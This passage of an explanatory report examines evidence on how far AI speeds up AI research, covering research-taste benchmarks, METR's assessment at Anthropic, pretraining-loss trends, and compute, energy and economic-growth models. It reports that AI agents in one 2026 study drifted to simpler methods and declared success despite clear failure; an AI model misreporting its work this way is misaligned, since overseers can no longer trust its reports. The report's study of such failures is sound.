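This reaches one half only when *e* is about 68 percent, so Claude would beat the human more often than not only if the human went wrong more than two-thirds of the time. A team could gain a lot by asking Claude only when its own plan was bad, but it would need taste to recognise when that was the case.

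### Predicting results and knowing when to stop

A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn took 1,173 experiments from their earlier runs and asked models to predict each score from the description and the scores before it. Guessing that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.61, on a scale where 1 is the typical change between experiments in that run. Chance variation in training and scoring keeps the error from falling below about 0.21. The best models have closed half of the gap between 0.61 and 0.21. If the trend continues, they will close 90 percent of it around October 2030, much slower progress than the three-month doubling in choosing experiments.

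None of these tests measures the decision to stop on its own, but some of the evidence is relevant to it. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. It also packed several training runs into one experiment and seldom abandoned an idea halfway unless the code had a bug.

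Some of this may be a habit that more thinking can correct. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while experiments ran, it often wrote down predictions and listed the results that would make it cancel a run. Its estimated multiplier rose by 38 percent, though the uncertainty range includes no gain.

Earlier systems failed more obviously. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have AI agents produce a machine learning paper from start to finish. Three failed while the agents were implementing or evaluating their idea. The agents drifted towards simpler methods when the planned one proved difficult, designed weak experiments, and declared success despite clear failure. Running more experiments can't make up for mistaking failures for successes, because later experiments build on those mistakes. However, the study dates from January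 2026, when the rapid improvement on Jaffe and Sherburn's problems was just beginning.

### Choosing the problem

Problem choice is harder to test because nobody can quickly check whether a problem was worth solving. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) instead used the judgment of experienced researchers. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers scored the same proposal higher 77 percent of the time.

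The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of the pairs. The scores of all the other models, including some of the best at general work, were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, newer models scored near chance or below it.

The models failed partly because, when both proposals in a pair answered the same question, they tended to choose the more direct answer, although they had been instructed not to focus on directness. Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so it must have been right on only about a quarter of the other 18. Developers might be able to fix a bias like this without improving the model's deeper judgment.

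The human standard is also unreliable. Before the discussions, Baig and colleagues found that researchers agreed with each other only 53 percent of the time, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. One reader of the forum version of *TASTE* estimated that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that neither they nor the models had the time or resources to form a considered opinion. Nobody carried out the proposals, so a model that disagreed with the researchers could have been right. The test gives good reason to doubt that models can replace expert reviewers, but it can't show whose choices would have led to more progress.

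Using a record of what researchers actually did avoids some of these problems. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave AI agents the literature of four research fields up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with papers that people published in 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in the human papers only 18 percent as well as those papers matched one another. The agents often chose the same problems as people, and gave the same reasons for studying them, but rarely chose the same approach. This is partly because any two human papers also share a problem more often than an approach.

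Zhong and colleagues tested whether AI proposals that resemble no human paper might be good ideas that people overlooked. They asked 11 reviewers to judge 192 proposals and papers without knowing which were which. On a scale of 0 to 100, the reviewers gave the human papers 71 for expected success and the AI proposals 50. The AI proposals that resembled no human paper scored lowest, at 47. However, Llama 4 Scout, the oldest model in the comparison, matched the most human ideas and got the lowest ratings, so resembling human work doesn't guarantee quality.

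When Zhong and colleagues had two of the models write up to 17 times as many proposals, the match with human ideas rose slowly and then levelled off well below the human level. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) likewise found that models' ideas cover a much narrower range than people's. In the formula above, every try has the same chance of success. But if a model keeps returning to the same few ideas, its later tries have almost no chance of finding one it has missed.

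In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that in political economy, the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Zhong and colleagues' agents, by contrast, found the right problems but the wrong approaches. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a popular problem isn't always an important one, and Zhong and colleagues didn't test the strongest models. Their agents also never learned whether an approach worked, whereas the models in Jaffe and Sherburn's study saw the result of each experiment before choosing the next. This difference suggests that models depend heavily on feedback to find a good approach.

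### Many tries against a few good ideas

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is the clearest case of repeated trials making up for a lack of taste. It covers ten kinds of bad behaviour that existing benchmarks can measure, such as deception and flattery. For each one, five AI agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, looking for training methods that reduced the behaviour in a small open model. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, saw the score and tried again.

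For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten problems. On all seven, the best AI method beat the best human idea, which took the agents 6.4 hours on average. The methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on larger models, so the agents had done more than tailor their methods to the scores.

The contest was uneven. The people submitted 30 ideas, about four per problem, and couldn't revise them after seeing a result. The winning AI method was the best of roughly 150, so luck inflated its score. Suppose each human idea had a 20 percent chance of working well and each AI idea only 2 percent. Four human ideas would then produce at least one success 59 percent of the time, while 150 AI ideas would do so 95 percent of the time. The AI could make up for a much lower success rate with more tries because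 each took only half an hour on one chip.

Chen and colleagues make a similar point, and treat the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks and AI searches for methods. They also started 30 new runs from a human idea, and these did no better than runs in which the agents chose their own direction. On problems like these, human taste in methods added little once the agents could test ideas easily.

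But people had already decided which ten failures mattered and how to measure them. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues that even if every task with a numerical score were automated, people would still have to decide which scores are worth raising. An AI company might similarly have to decide whether to improve today's models further or start on a different approach.

### Whether taste is an ordinary skill

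Eli Lifland, who built the AI Futures Model with Daniel Kokotajlo and others, treats research taste as a quantity that rises with AI capability like any other skill. In the model, research effort is taste multiplied by the rate at which a laboratory can run experiments. Let *m* be the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute, and let β measure, as before, how quickly improvements get harder to find. If chips and the rate of experiments stay fixed, progress speeds up when

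m > β

With β at 1, the thousandfold gain in the earlier example takes 56 years if *m* is 0.5, 6.3 years if *m* is 1, and 1.8 years if *m* is 1.5. Lifland's chosen inputs gave a 38 percent chance that better taste alone would keep AI progress accelerating. Many simulations without this effect still reached superintelligence quickly.

The forecast depends on an estimate of how far an AI's taste could exceed a person's. One version assumes that a researcher three standard deviations above the median has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste, so an AI nine standard deviations above would have 3.7³, or about 50, times as much. A survey of 12 people gives some support for a steady rise like this within the human range, but nobody has observed a researcher far outside that range. The model also limits how good taste can get.

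Jaffe and Sherburn put their own measurements into the model. Since December 2025, the multiplier on their problems has doubled with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, whereas Kokotajlo had assumed about 8. With their figure, the chance that taste alone produces an acceleration rises from 51 to 88 percent, and the median date for superintelligence moves from mid-2030 to late 2028. The faster doubling also strengthens the feedback loop that Cunningham and colleagues, whose estimate left out taste, judged too weak to sustain itself. In a laboratory with no human researchers, the loop would then sustain itself over most of the range they consider plausible.

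These are extrapolations from eight small problems. They assume that taste improves as fast in large experiments as in small ones, and that skill at choosing problems improves as fast as skill at choosing experiments. Results from Baig and colleagues and from Hall and Myers are evidence against the second assumption.

One reason to doubt that training will give models research taste is that people acquire it slowly. A researcher who leads one large training run a year sees ten outcomes in a decade, and rarely learns what the rejected projects would have achieved. No benchmark measures that experience, and much of it is never written down. If choosing good problems depends on that experience, a model could practise small experiments millions of times without gaining it.

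AI systems do have some advantages here. Because copies of a model can share their experiment logs, each could study more large runs than any one person has led. Developers can also look for a measurable substitute for research quality, such as citations. According to *Today's Overview* (2026), a research digest, one team trained a model on 700,000 pairs of papers, with one highly cited and one rarely cited paper in each pair. The model predicted papers' impact better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did, even for papers from later years and from fields outside its training data. But papers can also attract citations because their subject is popular, and a paper that started a new approach might have had few citations for years.

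So far the evidence favours Lifland's view for choices that a model can test within hours. The sceptics have the better case on problem choice, though the tests of it are small and rely on disputed standards. If AI remains bad at choosing problems, people could keep doing it, since even a very large laboratory might need only a few such decisions a year. The laboratory would then have automated nearly all of its research, but the inevitability argument would no longer apply, because progress would still depend on the people making those decisions.

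## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

AI companies and outside researchers have published figures for how much AI speeds up the companies' research, ranging from less than 2 times to more than 50 times. These figures often measure different things. Some measure how much faster AI makes a single task, such as writing a program. Others measure the increase in effective research labour, which is the useful work a research team gets done. Others measure the speedup in capabilities progress, which is the rate at which each new model improves on the last.

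In one of Anthropic's recurring tests, a model has to make training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Researchers also do a lot of work that such a test leaves out, so the result doesn't mean that Anthropic's research is 52 times as fast.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a more careful test of a single task. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment prevented the better researchers from all choosing the better model. But nobody worked without AI, so the result doesn't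 show how much either model helps compared with using none.

Effective labour is harder to define. In Redwood Research's terms, AI gives a company a fourfold "serial labor acceleration" if the company would be equally happy for its technical staff to lose all their AI tools but do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that this is worth more than having four times as many employees, who would partly duplicate each other's work. According to the post, it is very unlikely that Anthropic's models were providing a fourfold gain.

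### From lines of code to research labour

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each merged about eight times as much code per day as they had before AI wrote much of it. Anthropic warned that this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain.

Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, tried to work out what the figure implies for research labour. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic formula gives

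gain in labour = (gain in code)^½ × (gain in other work)^½ = 8^½ × 1 ≈ 2.8

The gain in labour stays between 2.7 and 3 whether code and other work are poor or good substitutes for each other. If they are poor substitutes, researchers who code faster will move to other work, so coding must have become about 23 times as fast for code output to rise eightfold. If they are good substitutes, researchers will spend most of their time coding, so a speed-up of about 5 times is enough.

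The quality of the code matters more.

| Assumption | Gain in research labour |
|---|---|
| All code is equally useful and AI helps only with coding | 2.8 times |
| AI also makes other work 1.3 times as fast | 3.2 times |
| AI helps less with the most important code | 2.3 to 2.7 times |
| AI helps less with important code and also writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same job | 1.8 to 2.1 times |

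Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree. The gain could be smaller if researchers now write many programs they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a web page for watching long-running agents.

Anthropic's employees report larger gains, a median of fourfold in March 2026 and, informally, about twelvefold by the autumn. Such estimates are often wrong. In a 2025 METR experiment, software developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. The tools have improved enormously since then, but the experiment shows how far off a sincere answer can be. METR's own survey (2026) asks separately about speed and the value of the work, and acknowledges that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. METR (2026) also reviewed an Anthropic staff survey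 from February and concluded that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

### Cotra's conversion

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works in the other direction, from progress in capabilities back to labour. Cotra starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and asks how much faster the company's researchers would have to work to cause this.

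Effective compute grows at the sum of the growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Suppose each used to contribute 1 unit of growth a year, for a total of 2. If training compute grows no faster than before, doubling the total to 4 requires 3 units from algorithms, so algorithmic progress has to triple. If algorithms had supplied two-thirds of the original growth, their progress would have to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it are both uncertain.

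To get from algorithmic progress to labour, Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally. Research effort is then the square root of their product, as in the σ = 1 case of the formula for experiments. With no extra compute,

gain in labour = (gain in algorithmic progress)²

so algorithmic progress that is 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner, and AI has to help more and more just to keep up the new pace. Cotra therefore guesses that Anthropic's researchers now get about ten times as much done. She compares this to a "time warp bubble" in which they live through ten days for every day outside.

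The squaring step depends on how well labour can replace compute. Kwa cites a rule from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that gives labour slightly more weight than compute, which makes the range about 3.5 to 7 instead of 4 to 9. With the estimate of σ that Epoch AI borrowed from manufacturing, the range is about 5 to 22 before allowing for diminishing returns.

Cotra notes that her figure of ten is close to the twelvefold gain that staff report, but such reports are unreliable, so the match is only weak support for her figure. Her figure also fits poorly with Kwa's estimate. If labour was 2.5 times as effective in the second quarter, its effectiveness would have had to double twice by October to reach ten. The estimates may differ because AI helps with far more than coding and Kwa's calculation leaves out that other help, or because one of them is badly wrong.

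### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The doubled pace in Cotra's calculation comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main figures, which use Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

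| Measurement | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Anthropic made progress at 1.9 times the earlier pace, or nearly two years' worth in one year. The figure is lower when all developers are included, and METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

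The shape of the rise is also open to dispute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with the same pace before and after. The unreleased models that METR saw make a jump alone unlikely. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum user redrew the graph and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old pace also fit the data quite well. A jump might happen only once, so it matters how much of the doubling came from it.

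The index mostly measures well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how closely the scores track real-world usefulness. Some of the benchmarks are also nearly saturated, with models already scoring close to the maximum. This can hide improvement, so the true acceleration could be larger than the scores suggest. In August, Anthropic didn't believe AI had doubled the speed of its research, but it had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were saturating too (Benzinga, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an unpublished version of Anthropic's August report estimated a speed-up just below twofold and called more than twofold plausible.

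METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but guesses that AI now causes about 80 percent of the acceleration. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI's contribution alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

People have sped up AI progress before without much help from AI. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration on three of four measures around the time companies introduced reasoning models and began using much more reinforcement learning. The fourth measure, which allowed models only five attempts at a programming problem and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. A new training method can therefore raise many scores at once, and we can't tell from an index alone whether people or AI systems found it.

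METR had better evidence about the cause, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgment on the most important questions. METR accepts no payment from the companies it assesses, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

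METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". So the company with the doubled pace still relies on people for essential work, whereas the inevitability argument assumes a system that can do the research without them.

### What OpenAI's agents can finish alone

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in October its agents completed without human help an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Their success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for code that serves models to users.

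A longer project is much harder to finish than any one of its parts. If a project consists of five such tasks, and success on each is independent, agents with a 46 percent success rate on each task would complete the project about 2 percent of the time, up from less than 0.1 percent at the March rate. So success on whole projects could still be rare even while it grows very quickly.

The success rate also depends on which tasks researchers give agents. As agents improve, people probably trust them with harder work, which would lower the rate and hide some of the progress. If people instead learn to avoid the tasks that agents fail at, the rate will rise even without a better model. A completed task may also save little time if someone has to check it carefully. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of AI a day.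 That figure shows how much OpenAI is willing to spend on this help, but it doesn't measure how much faster the research gets done.

AI models remain weaker at work that nobody can score automatically. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

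### The fall in pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before post-training shapes its behaviour. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record on this measure and proposed it as a basis for shared safety standards.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Steady growth in compute should have slowed the decline instead, because each further reduction in loss usually takes a larger increase in compute than the last.

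The sevenfold figure is based on loss, which leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, so it does not show that OpenAI's models are becoming useful seven times as fast. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Loss also barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the models became far more capable. Because progress in loss was so slow in the earlier period, any later improvement looks dramatic as a ratio.

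Capability indices don't show the same break in trend. On 5 December, METR researchers offered a hypothesis for the mismatch, which is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

Some of the break could also come from how performance was measured. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the test sample is small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into the units its models predict, which can affect the score. Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

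Even if the break is real, AI may not have caused it. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum post, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then solved the problem. Two years of ordinary human research would then have reached its models at about the same time, followed by larger training runs that the company could already afford. This fits the long flat stretch and the sudden drop in loss in early 2026. If this explanation is right, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas the fast decline could continue if AI is finding the improvements.

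Counting discoveries avoids some of the problems with loss and benchmarks. In an August 2026 study listed among METR's *Notes*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had increased the rate of discovery. Such records include work that no benchmark designer planned, but a simple count gives a minor bug the same weight as a famous theorem. The study also predates the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October. And a surge of theorems wouldn't by itself show that AI companies were finding better training methods, which are harder to check.

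### Why a doubled pace may not keep rising

Cotra argues that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. But a lasting increase in research effort may raise the pace of progress only temporarily.

In the earlier case, β is 1 and research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year. If AI suddenly doubled research effort and its help stayed at that level, progress would be twice as fast at first but would gradually return to its old pace, because researchers would reach the harder problems sooner. To keep progress at twice the old pace, AI would have to help more and more.

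| Time after AI's help begins | Pace if AI keeps doubling effort | Gain in effort needed for a steady doubled pace |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 times | 2 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 3.5 times |
| 1 year | 1.2 times | 6 times |
| 2 years | 1.06 times | 18 times |

A single measurement of a doubled pace fits either case, and also fits a pace that is still rising. METR's figure covers a whole year, during which AI's help almost certainly grew. But Anthropic's outside inputs also grew, and acceleration is self-sustaining only if it continues without that growth. If AI researchers did more work partly because the company gave them more chips, that part of the growth would end when the supply of chips stopped rising.

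In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) breaks the feedback loop into three stages. In the first, a better model adds research labour, and he now thinks this effect is much stronger than he had believed. In the second, the extra labour has to produce more research effort despite limited compute. The doubled pace is evidence against the extreme view that extra labour is nearly useless without faster growth in compute. It doesn't test the more moderate view that limited compute would cap progress at several times today's pace, or the possibility that the best new algorithms only work at ever larger scales.

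In the third stage, more research effort has to produce better models. Davidson thinks the evidence also slightly strengthens this stage, since some progress seems to have come more easily than expected. Someone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should raise their estimate of this stage the most, unless hiring or experiment compute also grew faster. Overall, Davidson thinks an intelligence explosion has become more likely but is "far from inevitable". METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

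AI companies could narrow the disagreement by publishing their gains in algorithmic efficiency alongside the growth of their staff, the compute they use for experiments and the compute they use to run AI researchers. Outsiders could then estimate how much of the acceleration would remain if staff and compute stopped growing. Loss figures would also be more informative if companies gave the training compute for each model, since a better algorithm and a larger training run can reduce loss by the same amount.

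A company could also run a longer version of METR's randomised test, giving similar teams the same chips and several months to improve a training method. Some teams would use the newest model, some an older one and some no AI. Repeating this for each new model would show how much research effort rises with each point on the capabilities index. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the rise at about 9 percent per point and think a self-sustaining loop needs 15 percent.

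## Energy, money and the decision to continue

The inevitability argument leaves out the cost of computing. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on it between July and September 2026, and that spending has been growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The company's doubled pace of progress is therefore weak evidence of what an automated researcher could do on a fixed budget.

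### When a high cost only causes delay

Suppose general intelligence would cost a million times as much as anyone can pay today. If the cost halves every year, it becomes affordable in 20 years. If the money available also doubles every year, the wait is only ten years. In general,

years to wait = ln(cost / money available) / (ln f + ln g)

where the cost falls by a factor of f each year and the money grows by a factor of g. The same formula works for energy or chips.

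A high cost prevents general intelligence only if it always exceeds the available budget. Suppose the cost can't fall below a thousand times today's budget, and the budget can't grow more than a hundredfold. Then nobody would ever build the system, even if the cost fell and the budget grew for decades. A funder could spread the cost over many years, but someone would have to keep paying throughout.

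The minimum energy needed to develop general intelligence is probably small. A person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations by the age of 30, on the estimate given earlier. At 10¹² operations per joule, chips would need about 280 megawatt-hours to match this. The data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle has a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI, so it could use that much energy in about 15 minutes. Running evolution again would take all of the world's energy for tens of millions of years. Whether people can afford general intelligence therefore depends mostly on which method the research finds.

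### How fast chips, power and spending are growing

The table combines figures from Epoch AI and the International Energy Agency (IEA). The electricity figures come from the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* and *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, the spending figures from Fitzgerald (2026), *Follow the CAPEX*, and the figure for the largest site from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

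| Quantity | Recent growth |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading language models | About 5 times a year since 2020 |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | About 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from 6 times in 2023 |
| Power capacity of the largest AI data centre | Doubling every 10 months since mid-2024 |
| Electricity used by all data centres | Up 17 percent in 2025, and projected to double between 2025 and 2030 |
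| Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta | Over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 percent in a year |

Training compute can't outgrow the supply of chips for long. If a training run takes 1 percent of the world's new computing power, and each year's run needs five times as much as the last while supply grows 2.5-fold, a single run will need the entire new supply in under seven years. A speaker in an Epoch AI discussion of AI in 2040 thought that growth in training compute had probably already fallen below fivefold a year.

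Electricity currently limits how fast companies can add data-centre capacity more than how much they can eventually add. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists the main causes of delay as gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory chips and advanced chip packaging. The agency expects data centres to use only about 3 percent of the world's electricity in 2030. If their use then doubled every 10 months, as the capacity of the largest site has, they would need all of it by about 2034.

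Money may run short sooner. Since 2023, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has grown about 70 percent a year, while cash from their operations has grown 23 percent. Epoch AI estimated that spending would overtake this cash around the third quarter of 2026. After that, the companies can only keep increasing their spending by using savings, borrowing or selling shares. The cash Amazon had left after investment fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, according to The Next Web (2026). Forecasts published by Vanguard in *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* show the largest cloud companies' spending levelling off at $1.1 to $1.2 trillion a year from 2027.

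The Information describes capital, not compute, as the main bottleneck, and reports an estimate by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that one gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) disagrees, at least for the near term. Investors agreed to lend nearly $50 billion for a building programme that Anthropic had announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Most of these loans were made safer by Broadcom and Google, which profit when Anthropic uses more of their chips and promised to cover part of any losses. But investors also lent $4.5 billion without such a promise, at 8.5 percent interest instead of 5.75 percent.

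The size of the economy sets a later limit. Investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4 percent of US GDP in early 2026, twice its earlier share. If that share grew by 60 percent a year, it would reach 100 percent in about nine years. Spending growth therefore has to slow well before 2035, unless AI makes the economy itself grow much faster.

### What a compute slowdown would do

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI progress. It measures progress by METR's time horizon, the length of software tasks that AI agents complete with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the tasks take humans. This time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while compute also grew exponentially.

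In their model, companies use compute to train larger models and to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Together these give

growth of time horizon = k × (1 + r) × growth of compute

Here k measures how strongly the time horizon responds to training compute when the algorithms stay the same. The 1 represents the effect of larger training runs, and r, the returns to research, represents the effect of better algorithms. If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast, doubling every 14 months instead of every seven.

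To check part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared language models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since models in one family share nearly the same algorithms. Time horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, flattening somewhat at the top. They call this evidence limited.

Using OpenAI's own projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, the model predicts that AI able to complete month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that completes them 80 percent of the time arrives seven years later than the old trend suggests. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown.

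The forecast can't show whether automated research would overcome a shortage of chips, because its model assumes that algorithmic progress depends only on experiment compute. Under that assumption, a million extra AI researchers would make no difference. Even with this pessimistic assumption, algorithms would keep improving if compute were frozen, but more and more slowly, like those of the fixed staff in the earlier growth example.

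### How AI could pay its own bill

AI could keep compute growing in several ways. It could design chips that do more calculations for the same money and energy. It could help run chip factories and build power stations, which would raise the number of chips that companies can buy and use. And it could earn money to buy more compute, which companies would use to train better models that earn still more.

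The revenue loop already operates inside AI companies. In the first five months of 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from about $9 billion to over $47 billion. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI companies still fund most of their spending with outside investment, so their budgets depend largely on what investors expect.

In their model, acceleration sustains itself if the combined strength of the research loop and the economic loops exceeds 1. Their rough figures put the research loop at about 0.56, so the economic loops would have to supply the other 0.44. The calculation uses a scale on which each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index multiplies capability by about 2.7. On that scale, a 1 percent rise in training compute raises capability by about 6.5 percent. To supply the 0.44, each extra point on the index would have to increase spending on training compute by about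 7 percent, or less if some of the money also went to experiments.

That figure is not implausible for a company whose revenue can grow fivefold in five months. But although a single company can buy more chips without changing their price much, a whole industry doing so will drive the price up until factories can meet the demand. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the research loop, and nobody has measured how strong those economic loops are.

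### The condition for explosive growth

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the whole economy with these loops included. Research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research everywhere. In the model, growth is explosive if the combined effect of the loops is stronger than the effect of ideas getting harder to find.

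A simplified example with two sectors shows why the connections between them matter. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in software speeds up software progress by 0.6 percent and chip progress by 0.5 percent, while a 1 percent improvement in chips speeds up chip progress by 0.6 percent and software progress by 0.5 percent. Neither sector could sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.6 is below 1. But when both improve by 1 percent, progress in each speeds up by 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 percent, and growth accelerates. With more sectors, growth accelerates if the largest eigenvalue of the table of these effects is above 1. This eigenvalue is the factor by which the network amplifies a balanced improvement.

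*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by the same economists, puts estimates of past returns to research into the model. With those estimates, automating 13 percent of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, and automating 8 percent would double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in chip research did about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating a task in the production of ordinary goods and services, because returns to research have diminished much less in hardware than elsewhere.

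In their best-known simulation, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors. The equations reach a "singularity", meaning infinite output, within six years. As with the strict intelligence explosion, this could not fully happen in reality, because no real economy could produce infinite output.

Davidson and colleagues describe the simulation as illustrative. It assumes that the outputs of different tasks combine as in the σ = 1 case of the formula for experiments, so an enormous amount of automated work can make up for a shortage of human work. They think bottlenecks matter in reality, but show that explosive growth remains possible if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. They add that an economy just past the threshold could take many decades to reach the singularity.

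### Tasks that only people can do

Bottlenecks are central to Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*. They treat the tasks in an economy as links in a chain, so that output depends mostly on the weakest ones. If machines did some tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed, total output would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where s is the share of the economy's spending that goes to those tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

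| σ | Gain from perfect software (2% of GDP) | Gain from perfect cognitive work (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. At that value, perfect software adds less than 1 percent to GDP, less than the 1.4 percent the United States already invests in computing infrastructure.

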